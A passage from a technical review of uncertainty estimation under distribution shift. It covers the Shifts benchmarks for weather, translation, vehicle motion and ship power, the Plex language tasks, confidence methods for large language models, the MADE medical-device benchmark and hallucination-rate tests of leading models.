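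Ensembling improved CatBoost's uncertainty far more than its accuracy. For temperature, the area under the error-retention curve on the combined test set fell from 2.320 with one model to 1.335 with ten. The single model's average squared error was about 4.67, so ranking its predictions at random would have given an area of about 2.33, which means its uncertainty was almost useless for ranking errors by size. A single FT-Transformer had an area of 1.386, nearly as good as the ten CatBoost models, so the value of an ensemble depends heavily on the kind of model in it.

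The best measure of uncertainty depended on what it was used for. The table shows how well four measures from the same CatBoost ensemble worked for finding wrong precipitation forecasts and for detecting shifted data.

| Measure | Finding errors (F1 area) | Detecting shift (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58.2% | 0.662 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57.9% | 0.668 |
| Mutual information | 57.0% | 0.834 |
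| Reverse mutual information | 56.9% | 0.837 |

Confidence and entropy measure total uncertainty, and the other two only its epistemic part. *Reverse mutual information* is the average divergence from the ensemble's averaged prediction to each member's own prediction:

$$\text{RMI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar{p} \,\|\, p_m\big)$$

Ordinary mutual information is the same average with the two distributions swapped.

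At a station in a familiar climate where the temperature is near freezing, every member might give rain and snow a probability of 50% each. At a second station, in a new climate, half of the members might give rain 95% and the other half 75%, for an average of 85%. The forecast for the first station is more likely to be wrong, and confidence ranks it as more uncertain. But the members disagree only at the second station, so reverse mutual information ranks that station as less familiar. A score for finding errors should therefore include noise, but in a score for detecting a new climate, noise mostly hides the disagreement between members.

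The choice of measure mattered much less for finding errors than for detecting the shift. With the ensemble's accuracy of 57.3%, a random order would produce an F1 area of about 48% and a perfect one about 71%. The best and worst measures differed by 1.3 points, only about 6% of that range. The choice of model also affected the two tasks differently. For precipitation, the FT-Transformer ensemble had a better F1 area than CatBoost (59.0%) but was worse at detecting the shift, with an AUROC of 0.764 for both kinds of mutual information.

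### Translation: from news to Reddit

The translation models learned from 62 million pairs of English and Russian sentences, mostly from news and parliamentary texts. The familiar test set has 3,000 news sentences, while the shifted one has 3,063 sentences from the discussion site Reddit, with slang, emojis, spelling mistakes and missing punctuation. Professional editors corrected the English before translators put it into Russian, so the reference translations show what a model should produce despite the mistakes in the original.

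The baseline is an ensemble of three large Transformers. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 30.1 on news to 21.5 on Reddit. A single model scored 29.5 and 21.0. Ensembling therefore gained about half a point on each, a small amount compared with the drop of 8.5 points. (BLEU scores on different texts are only roughly comparable, and the Reddit sentences are also much shorter.)

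Choosing better among the translations the model had already produced could have improved the score more than ensembling did. For each sentence, the ensemble proposes five translations and gives each a confidence. Malinin and colleagues scored them with GLEU, a version of BLEU for single sentences. The average, weighted by confidence, was 27.2. Always choosing the best of the five would have raised it to 33.3, whereas replacing a single model with the ensemble raised it by only 0.4.

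The ensemble also reduced the area under the error-retention curve slightly, from 34.80 to 34.57, but almost entirely because its translations were better. Random orders would have given 36.62 for the single model and 36.40 for the ensemble, nearly the same difference. The uncertainty was more useful for recognising Reddit sentences, with an AUROC of 0.801 for the ensemble and 0.792 for a single model.

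### Driving: from Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

The driving data contain 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars in six places. The model receives a map and the movements of surrounding vehicles and pedestrians for the first five seconds, then predicts the path of a vehicle for the next five. The standard training set has 388,406 scenes, all from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, and include rain and snow.

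A driver at a junction may turn either way, so the model can predict up to five paths, each with a confidence. This makes errors harder to score. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right. If a model predicts both outcomes with 50% confidence in each, one prediction will be exactly right and the other 20 metres off, so its confidence-weighted average error is 10 metres. A model that predicts only a path straight ahead is also 10 metres off, even though the car will not end up there.

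Malinin and colleagues therefore introduced the *corrected negative log-likelihood* (cNLL), which gives credit for having the true path among the predictions:

$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln \sum_{d} c_d \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\lVert y_t - s_t^{(d)}\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here c is the confidence in path d, s is the predicted position at time t, and y is the true position. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores 0. If we count only the final position in the example, the model with two outcomes scores −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the model that predicts straight ahead scores 10²/2 = 50.

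In the baseline ensembles, every member generates ten paths. All members then rate the probability of every path, and the ensemble keeps the five with the highest average ratings. Low ratings for these five indicate high uncertainty. Each ensemble uses either a simple behavioural-cloning network (BC), which learns to imitate recorded drivers, or a Deep Imitative Model (DIM), which can represent more complicated distributions of paths.

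| Model | cNLL, Moscow | cNLL, new cities | Area under error-retention curve | Shift AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one network | 60.2 | 98.8 | 12.91 | 0.528 |
| BC, five networks | 57.8 | 95.0 | 10.57 | 0.521 |
| DIM, one network | 50.5 | 76.0 | 14.32 | 0.518 |
| DIM, five networks | 51.2 | 78.9 | 15.16 | 0.509 |

Using five networks improved the error-retention area for BC but made it slightly worse for DIM when the error was the cNLL. When the error was the weighted distance, five networks improved the area for both. BC had larger cNLL errors than DIM but a smaller area, so its uncertainty better identified the scenes with large errors. A single BC network with Monte Carlo dropout had an area of 10.22, slightly better than the five-network ensemble.

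None of these models could tell new cities from Moscow much better than chance. Malinin and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about other drivers' intentions is so high everywhere that it hides the effect of a new city. Yandex also deliberately included more scenes on which its prediction system had failed, which may have made the Moscow data unusually difficult.

By the benchmark's principle, a model doesn't have to detect that a city is new if it still predicts well there. But the five-network BC ensemble's average error was about 65% higher in the new cities. If its uncertainty followed its error closely, it should also have been noticeably higher there, unless a few very large errors account for most of the increase.

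### How much did the ensembles improve the ranking?

The next table shows how far each area falls below the one expected from a random order, to separate the ensembles' better uncertainty estimates from their better predictions.

| Task | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (CatBoost) | about 1% | 33% |
| Precipitation (CatBoost) | 19% | 23% |
| Translation | 5% | 5% |
| Driving (BC) | 62% | 68% |
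| Driving (DIM) | 48% | 47% |

Ensembles greatly improve the ranking of errors only for the temperature forecasts. The rows are hard to compare, because a few enormous errors can make a large reduction possible, as in driving, while errors that are all similar in size limit it, as in translation. Still, uncertainty in translation detected the shift fairly well but ranked errors poorly, and in driving it did the reverse. In the Shifts 2.0 paper, Malinin and colleagues warn that a model may do well on one fixed test set by luck, and they put more trust in findings that hold on every task. The benefit of ensembles for ranking errors does not hold on every task here.

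### The 2021 challenge

The organisers also ran a public competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries developed models, and 17 teams and individuals entered the final phase. Ivan Bondarenko won the weather track, and Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge* page lists Alexei Postnikov as the winner in driving. Nobody won the translation track because no entry beat the organisers' ensemble.

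*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes an ensemble of 20 neural networks with 18 hidden layers each. It had a lower error-retention area for temperature than the CatBoost ensemble, 1.141 compared with 1.335. The networks also learn a simpler task, grouping the rows by approximate temperature, before their final layers predict the exact temperature and its uncertainty.

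Bondarenko argues that decision trees are poorly suited to shifted data because they cannot extrapolate. A tree divides the inputs into ranges and gives the same answer throughout each one. If its highest range begins at 30, it treats an input of 50 exactly like one of 31, whereas a neural network can continue the trend. Bondarenko's evidence is an artificial example, but the organisers' results fit the argument. Their CatBoost and FT-Transformer ensembles were about equally accurate on familiar climates, but the FT-Transformer ensemble was more accurate on new ones.

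The choice of neural networks may explain most of the winning margin. The organisers' FT-Transformer ensemble scored 1.168, and combining it with CatBoost gave 1.151, very close to the winning score.

In the driving track, two of the top three entries took different approaches. Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, came second without an ensemble. One network represents the roads and vehicles as a graph and predicts the paths, and a second estimates uncertainty with SNGP, the method behind T5-Plex's Gaussian-process layer. Pustynnikov and Eremeev trained on half the data with one graphics processor and reached an error-retention area of 2.619, about a quarter of the best ensemble's 10.57 in the baseline table. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, used a new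 architecture with self-attention, the mechanism at the core of Transformers, and reached 8.637.

The second-placed team beat the baseline almost entirely because its predictions were better. Its average cNLL was 15.6, compared with 65.2 for the five-network BC ensemble on the same mixed test set. Ranking the team's predictions at random would have given an area of 7.8, half its average cNLL. Ranking them by estimated uncertainty reduced that area by 66%, compared with a 68% reduction for the BC ensemble. The team's single SNGP model therefore ranked its errors about as well as the ensemble ranked its own, with less computation.

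### Later work on the driving data

Several later studies tried to improve the uncertainty estimates. *Shifts* had used a single score both to rank errors and to detect shift. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) used a separate module for each. One fits a mixture of bell curves to the features of Moscow scenes and flags scenes with improbable features. The other predicts the model's loss, as Kirchhof and colleagues did for images. Both use a frozen encoder, the part of the network that turns a scene into features, so they don't affect the predicted paths. The paper reports improvements of 2.8% in shift detection and 10.1% in uncertainty estimation over earlier methods. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) instead trains the BC and DIM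 baselines with an extra loss term that encourages uncertainty to match error.

Shift detection remained weak until De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised the AUROC to 0.710. The mixture of bell curves had reached 0.568. Their method uses the fact that the first five seconds of each scene are already known:

1. Split the vehicle's observed path into an earlier and a later half.
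2. Train an extra output network on Moscow scenes to predict the later half from the earlier one, leaving the original encoder frozen.
3. In a new scene, compare this prediction with the observed later half and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs h of the extra network's last layer, and use its length as the score for unfamiliarity:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$$

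The gradient measures how strongly the network's internal features would have to change to fit the observed path. Surprisingly, the loss itself detected the shift barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51.

The two can differ because the network predicts a spread as well as a position. For one coordinate with a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, and leaving out a constant, the loss and the size of its gradient are

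$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu}\right| = \frac{|y-\mu|}{\sigma^2}$$

A prediction with σ = 1 that misses by 2 metres has a loss of 2 and a gradient of 2. A more confident one with σ = 0.5 that misses by 1.16 metres also has a loss of 2, but its gradient is 4.6. Part of the method's success may therefore come from its sensitivity to confident mistakes.

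On the Shifts data, De Vita and colleagues tested only whether the score detects new cities and weather, not whether it ranks prediction errors. On Argoverse, another driving dataset, they removed certain manoeuvres from the training data and then tried to detect them. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.79, but the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had *smaller* gradients than the familiar ones, which they attribute to unstable training. A developer without examples of the shift would not know whether to treat large or small gradients as a warning.

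A simulator provided a more direct test of safety. One second before a collision at an intersection, the score separated scenes that ended in a crash from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.679 for the best alternative. Computing the score took about 3 to 4 milliseconds, fast enough for use in a moving car.

These studies sometimes call their driving models "pretrained", meaning that the path predictor was trained before the uncertainty module was added. Both parts learned from driving data, so the studies do not test pretraining on a large general dataset.

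### Power use at sea

Besides a brain lesion task, Shifts 2.0 added one on predicting how much engine power a cargo ship needs. Malinin and colleagues used sensor readings taken every minute over four years, with features such as the ship's speed, its depth in the water and the weather. A model that underestimates power could leave a ship short of fuel. The familiar and shifted data differ in wind speed and time period. The shift is more than a covariate shift, because the relation between features and power also changes over time as marine growth builds up on the hull and sensors drift.

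Crews rarely sail fast in severe weather, so real data contain few examples of it. A model could learn a false connection between speed and calm seas without losing accuracy on the ordinary test set. To check for this, the team used a physics model to simulate 2.5 million cases that cover all combinations of conditions evenly.

The table compares ensembles of ordinary neural networks, variational networks (a Bayesian method) and a symbolic model from the company DeepSea. Errors are in kilowatts, and areas are in units of 100,000 square kilowatts.

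| Ensemble | Error, real familiar | Error, real shifted | Error, simulated combinations | Area, real | Area, simulated combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,427 | 9.52 | 4.20 |
| Variational networks | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,446 | 9.13 | 4.32 |
| Symbolic model | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,204 | 13.56 | 4.41 |

A single variational network had an error-retention area of 9.57 on the real data, almost the same as ten ordinary networks together. The symbolic model was the least accurate on the real data but the most accurate on the simulated combinations, where it may have had an advantage because the correct answers also came from formulas. The ordinary networks made larger errors than the symbolic model on the simulated data, but they still had a smaller error-retention area because their uncertainty was better at showing where their errors were.

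## How do language models fare across uncertainty tasks?

The 2022 Plex study is still a useful starting point because Tran and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on the same three language tasks and on shifted versions of each. The study's language model, T5-Plex, is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest version has 880 million weights, while some current language models have around a trillion, and it picks from fixed lists of labels instead of writing free text.

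### T5-Plex's three tasks

- **Inference between sentences (MNLI):** The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The dataset has 433,000 pairs from fiction, government reports, magazine articles and other sources. One shifted version, MNLI-mismatched, comes from other genres, such as fundraising letters. Another, HANS, has pairs in which a shortcut fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both contain the same words.
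- **Toxic comments:** The training data are about 200,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, roughly 10% of them toxic. The shifted data are comments from news websites, written in later years. A separate test uses only comments that mention a gender, sexual orientation, ethnic group or religion, because a model may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.
- **Requests to a chatbot (NaLUE):** Tran and colleagues merged and relabelled three older collections to get more than 50,000 requests with about 260 possible intents. The model answers with three labels, from general to specific. "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats" becomes FoodDelivery, Uber, Order. One shifted test covers 28 rare intents, and two others contain requests that the chatbot can't handle.

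### Which method did best?

In selective prediction, an ensemble of networks with Gaussian-process last layers almost always performed best on sentence pairs and chatbot requests, but it needs about ten times as much memory and computation as a single model. Plex and plain BatchEnsemble also did well on these two tasks, and both beat the ordinary deep ensemble while using far less memory and computation. On toxic comments, Monte Carlo dropout performed best.

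Tran and colleagues attribute this to the data. They argue that estimating uncertainty in the last layer is enough when the training examples come from a fairly simple distribution. The toxic-comment data have very unequal classes and noisy labels, so representing uncertainty inside the network helps too. Suppose the earlier layers, trained mostly on harmless comments, give a rare kind of insult the same features as a friendly remark. The last layer receives only those features, so it has no information showing that the insult is unusual. Dropout also switches off units in earlier layers, so its predictions for the insult may vary from one pass to the next.

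This account doesn't fully explain the result. Plex lost to dropout on toxic comments even though it contains BatchEnsemble, which Tran and colleagues give as an example of a method that represents uncertainty inside the network. This is possibly because the members of Plex's BatchEnsemble share all but the last two blocks of layers. The tasks also differ in much more than class balance. Training on the same comments with several ratios of toxic to harmless ones would test the effect of class balance more directly.

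Most comments in the toxic comments task are harmless, so even a model that called every comment harmless would have a low ECE. Tran and colleagues therefore left the task out of their ECE averages.

On the remaining language data, calibration depended more on the uncertainty method than on model size. The medium-sized Plex was better calibrated on average than the plain large model. Plex ranked its errors better as it got larger. From the small version to the large one, calibration AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.860 on sentence pairs, but only from 0.905 to 0.913 on toxic comments. Plex's additions seem to work well only in a fairly large network. Among the small models, Plex was often one of the weaker methods in selective prediction, and the plain model did best on chatbot requests.

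### Requests outside the chatbot's scope

NaLUE includes two tests of unknown classes. In the easier one, the requests are unrelated to any service the chatbot offers. In the harder one, Tran and colleagues treated 20% of the intents in each known domain as unknown. For example, a bank's chatbot might have a label for requests to open an account but not for requests to close one.

The score for unfamiliarity is the average entropy of the labels the model produces, each conditional on the ones before it:

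$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H\big(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x\big)$$

with L = 3. The table also gives the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a detector can find the unknown requests without flagging many known ones.

| Method | Unrelated requests, AUROC | Near requests, AUROC | Near requests, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.987 | 0.877 | 0.535 |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 0.981 | 0.854 | 0.491 |
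| Gaussian-process layer | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.616 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.627 |
| Plex | 0.997 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 | 0.558 |
| Gaussian-process ensemble | 0.999 | 0.916 | 0.625 |

Even the plain model detected unrelated requests almost perfectly. On closely related requests, dropout scored 0.917 and Plex 0.890. BatchEnsemble alone also beat Plex, so adding the Gaussian-process layer made BatchEnsemble worse, although the same layer improved the plain model and the deep ensemble. The heteroscedastic layer, which Tran and colleagues chose for images, came last. A method's effect on one model or type of data therefore did not reliably predict its effect on others.

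Averaging entropy over the three labels may make near requests harder to detect. If a customer asks to close an account, the model can be rightly certain about the first two labels and unsure only about the third. An entropy of 1.5 bits on the third label then raises the average by only 0.5 bits.

### Confidence in free text

A chatbot can express the same answer in many ways, so the probability of a sentence is not the probability that its answer is right. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and its possible replies are "Canberra" (50%), "It's Canberra" (40%) and "Sydney" (10%). The model assigns a total probability of 90% to Canberra, but its most likely reply has a probability of only 50%.

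Researchers estimate the confidence of such models in three main ways:

- **Token probabilities:** A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. One can average the entropies, as in NaLUE, or compute the *perplexity*, $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_l \ln p_l\big)$. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a perplexity of 1.11. If the last one has a probability of 0.1 instead, the perplexity is 2.31. This takes a single pass, but the developer must make the probabilities available.
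- **Agreement between samples:** The tester asks the same question several times, with some randomness, and measures how much the answers differ. This needs no access to probabilities but costs several passes. A model that repeats the same false answer every time will look certain.
- **The model's own statement:** The tester asks the model how confident it is. This is cheap and works with any chatbot.

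### Suites for large language models

*LM-Polygraph*, a 2025 benchmark, compares uncertainty methods on several language tasks. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares them on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). It uses seven metrics, grouped into three dimensions. The ranking metrics include AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. It tests each method both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first. HumanEval's 164 programming problems are useful because unit tests determine whether an answer is right. For free text, somebody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and mistakes in that judgement also affect the uncertainty scores.

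A long answer can mix true and false statements, so one confidence value for the whole text may be of little use. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests uncertainty for each claim separately. The benchmark has 4,873 samples in English, French, Spanish and German from four open-weight models. It also includes 24 of the raw scores behind each token, so other researchers can try new methods without rerunning the models. The paper concludes that current methods could improve a lot in both accuracy and speed.

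The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is closer in breadth to a reliability suite. Its six tests include extracting facts from documents, deciding when to call a software tool, and answering hard multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Another test checks whether a decision stays the same when the tester reorders or rewords the options or negates the question. A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered is unreliable in a way that a calibration test on fixed questions can't detect.

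### Medical-device reports

The most detailed recent comparison covers only one task but many kinds of model. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) uses reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that malfunctioned or harmed patients. The model reads a report and selects all the labels that apply from a list of 1,154. On average, nearly nine apply to each report. Some labels apply to more than 1% of the reports and others to fewer than 0.01%.

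The training reports date from 2015 to 2023 and the test reports from July 2024 to June 2025. The FDA keeps publishing new reports, so researchers can test future models on reports published after their training ended. The scores below come from a representative sample of 10,288 test reports.

Agarwal and colleagues compared four approaches. Discriminative fine-tuning trains a network to output a probability for every label, as T5-Plex's successors in classification usually do. Generative fine-tuning trains the network to write the labels as text. The other two approaches don't change the weights, but put ten similar reports and their labels in the prompt. One uses ordinary chat models, and the other uses *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

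The team judges the uncertainty estimates by selective prediction. The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) compares the area A under the rejection curve with the areas for a random and a perfect order:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. The F1 scores in the next table are averages over labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. All figures are medians for the models in each group.

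| Approach | F1, all labels | F1, rarest labels | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Generative fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Prompting, chat models | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Prompting, reasoning models | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Generative fine-tuning gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates. Its PRR was the highest and varied least between models, ranging from 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.20 to 0.60 for the chat models. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher F1 after discriminative training (0.54 against 0.50) but a higher PRR after generative training (0.63 against 0.47). Part of the PRR gap may come from the scoring, since each generative model's PRR is the best of several token-based measures.

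Reasoning models were much better than the others at finding rare labels, but their uncertainty was close to useless in some cases. The lowest PRR was 0.05 and the highest 0.34. The Qwen3 family gives the clearest comparison because it includes chat and reasoning versions in the same sizes:

| Qwen3 size | F1, chat | F1, reasoning | PRR, chat | PRR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
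| 30 billion | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 235 billion | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

At every size, the reasoning version chose better labels, but its uncertainty was less informative. Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One plausible explanation is that a reasoning model has already chosen its labels by the time it writes the final answer. The tokens in that answer may then all have probabilities close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. If so, comparing several chains of reasoning could measure uncertainty better than using the token probabilities from one.

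The finding has a gap because GPT-5, which tied for the highest F1 (0.54) and did best on the rarest labels (0.34), has no PRR. OpenAI doesn't supply the token probabilities needed to calculate it. All the reasoning models in the comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the three sources of confidence on two of the chat models. The table gives the PRR for each:

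| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Qwen3, 235 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Token entropy and agreement combined | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| The model's own statement | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Sorting the reports by the models' stated confidence was no better than sorting them at random. The prompt asked for the labels and the confidence together, and asking for the confidence separately afterwards might produce better estimates. Combining entropy with agreement improved results by only 0.01 to 0.03 and took several times the computation, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend token entropy alone in most cases.

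Calibration ranked the models differently from PRR. Ordinary ECE is misleading here, as it was with toxic comments, because almost every label is absent from almost every report. For many labels, ECE was below 1% even though the model often missed them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore computed it only on reports where the label applied. The ideal confidence is then 100%, so the median error for discriminative fine-tuning, 0.59, means an average confidence of about 41%. The largest Qwen3 reasoning model had the lowest error, 0.45, although its PRR was lower than that of every fine-tuned model. But this measure assigns zero confidence to any label a generative model omits, so it partly rewards finding more labels.

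### How often do leading models guess?

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence score. They see either an answer or an admission that the model doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test this choice with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. A separate model then grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). From these counts, Jackson and colleagues compute

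$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, rather than among all its answers. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above 0. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, both with 39% of answers correct, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, although its accuracy was slightly lower, at 36%.

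In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones. On this version, leading models differ greatly in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

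A low rate doesn't by itself make a model the better choice, because some models decline questions that others get right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Opus 5.5 has an index of 48, which together with its hallucination rate implies an accuracy of about 65%. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is then about 17 for Opus 5.5, 5 for Carbon and 2 for Argon. Which model is best depends on what a wrong answer costs:

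| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| As much as a right answer gains | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Ten times as much | −108 | 12 | 27 |

Each of the three models comes first in one row. The middle row is the index itself.

The test also doesn't show why a model guesses. Opus 5.5 may be unable to identify its doubtful answers, or it may identify them and answer anyway. An instruction to answer only when confident doesn't specify how confident, so one model may answer at 30% confidence and another only at 90%. In selective prediction terms, the test measures one point on each model's accuracy-rejection curve. To draw the rest of the curve and compare models at the same abstention rate, a tester would need a confidence value for every answer.

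Hallucination rates also depend on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the previous version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Rates from different versions are therefore not comparable. Within a version, rates can differ widely between successive models. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the newer questions, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the test, so a model can know more facts than nearly all others and still guess often.

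### Tasks that language suites rarely test

Label uncertainty is the clearest gap in the testing. The language half of Plex has no task that measures it, although moderators often disagree about which comments are toxic. Jackson and colleagues filter out ambiguous questions so that each remaining question has a single correct answer. In MADE, only one person seems to have labeled each report, so we can't tell from the labels how often experts would disagree.

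Methods for estimating uncertainty that work on questions with one answer may fail on questions with several. Suppose a tester asks a model five times to name a novel by Jane Austen and gets five different titles, all correct. A measure of agreement between samples would indicate extreme uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) evaluates how the source of uncertainty affects these methods. It cites MAQA, a benchmark for uncertainty in the data, and *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026), which argues that uncertainty estimates for language models fail when questions are ambiguous.

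Unknown classes and learning from few examples also get little attention. Agarwal and colleagues exclude from MADE any label that the FDA introduced after December 2023. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would detect a new kind of device failure, which is arguably when a warning would be most useful. Its prompts always contain ten examples, so it doesn't show how confidence changes as more are added. All its test reports are also newer than its training reports. Without a test set from the training years, it can't show how much the uncertainty estimates deteriorate over time.

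## Does pretraining make ensembles and Bayesian methods unnecessary?

Much of the case for deep ensembles comes from networks trained from random weights. Pretraining weakens that case by improving the single model, which leaves less for an ensemble to fix. It also usually gives every member the same starting weights, which makes the members more alike.

One position is that size and pretraining now provide most of the benefits that ensembles used to. Fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a network trained on billions of images, and a developer with four times the compute can train a larger network instead of four copies of the old one. The opposing position is that a single network, however large, gives only one prediction for each input. Averaging several networks still cancels some of their mistakes, and disagreement between them indicates that a prediction may be wrong, which one network can't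 show in this way.

### Ensembles before large-scale pretraining

The best-known early evidence for ensembles under shift comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared ensembles of ten networks with ordinary networks, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference on images, text and online advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. With mild distortion, the methods had similar calibration errors. With stronger distortion, the ensembles were the most accurate and the best calibrated. (Variational inference did best on heavily shifted handwritten digits, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary ones.)

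An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one, so its advantage could come from its size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters per layer in the ordinary and dropout networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong distortion. Ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 members, but five members gave most of the benefit.

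The study also tested *temperature scaling*, the standard correction for a finished classifier. It divides the raw scores z by a single number T before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out familiar data. If the first of two labels scores 4 points higher than the second, T = 2 lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the labels doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. But T is the same for every input, so if accuracy on such predictions drops to 60% in a new setting, the model still gives them a confidence of 0.88. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the images became more distorted, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better.

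### One large model or four smaller ones?

Plex used pretrained models to repeat the comparison between making a model larger and adding more models to an ensemble. Each step up in model size takes about four times the compute, so Tran and colleagues could compare one larger model with an ensemble of four smaller ones at about equal compute. Adding ensemble members always helped, but the larger model tended to do better on both the overall reliability score and ImageNet accuracy.

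This looks like the reverse of the 2019 result, since doubling the filters in every layer also roughly quadruples a network's compute. The training data may explain the difference. A larger network pretrained on billions of images can use its extra weights, but a wider network trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet has no additional data to learn from.

Tran and colleagues also looked for a single quantity that predicts reliability, and found that the training loss on the pretraining data predicts it very well. The table shows how strongly this loss correlates with the vision scores, and does the same for the training loss on three of the smaller datasets. A correlation of −1 means that the score rises in a perfect straight line as the loss falls.

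| Training loss on | Overall score | Robust generalisation | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT (pretraining) | −0.977 | −0.973 | −0.762 | −0.982 |
| ImageNet | −0.566 | −0.957 | 0.038 | 0.440 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.517 | −0.965 | −0.271 | −0.360 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.494 | −0.909 | 0.173 | −0.376 |

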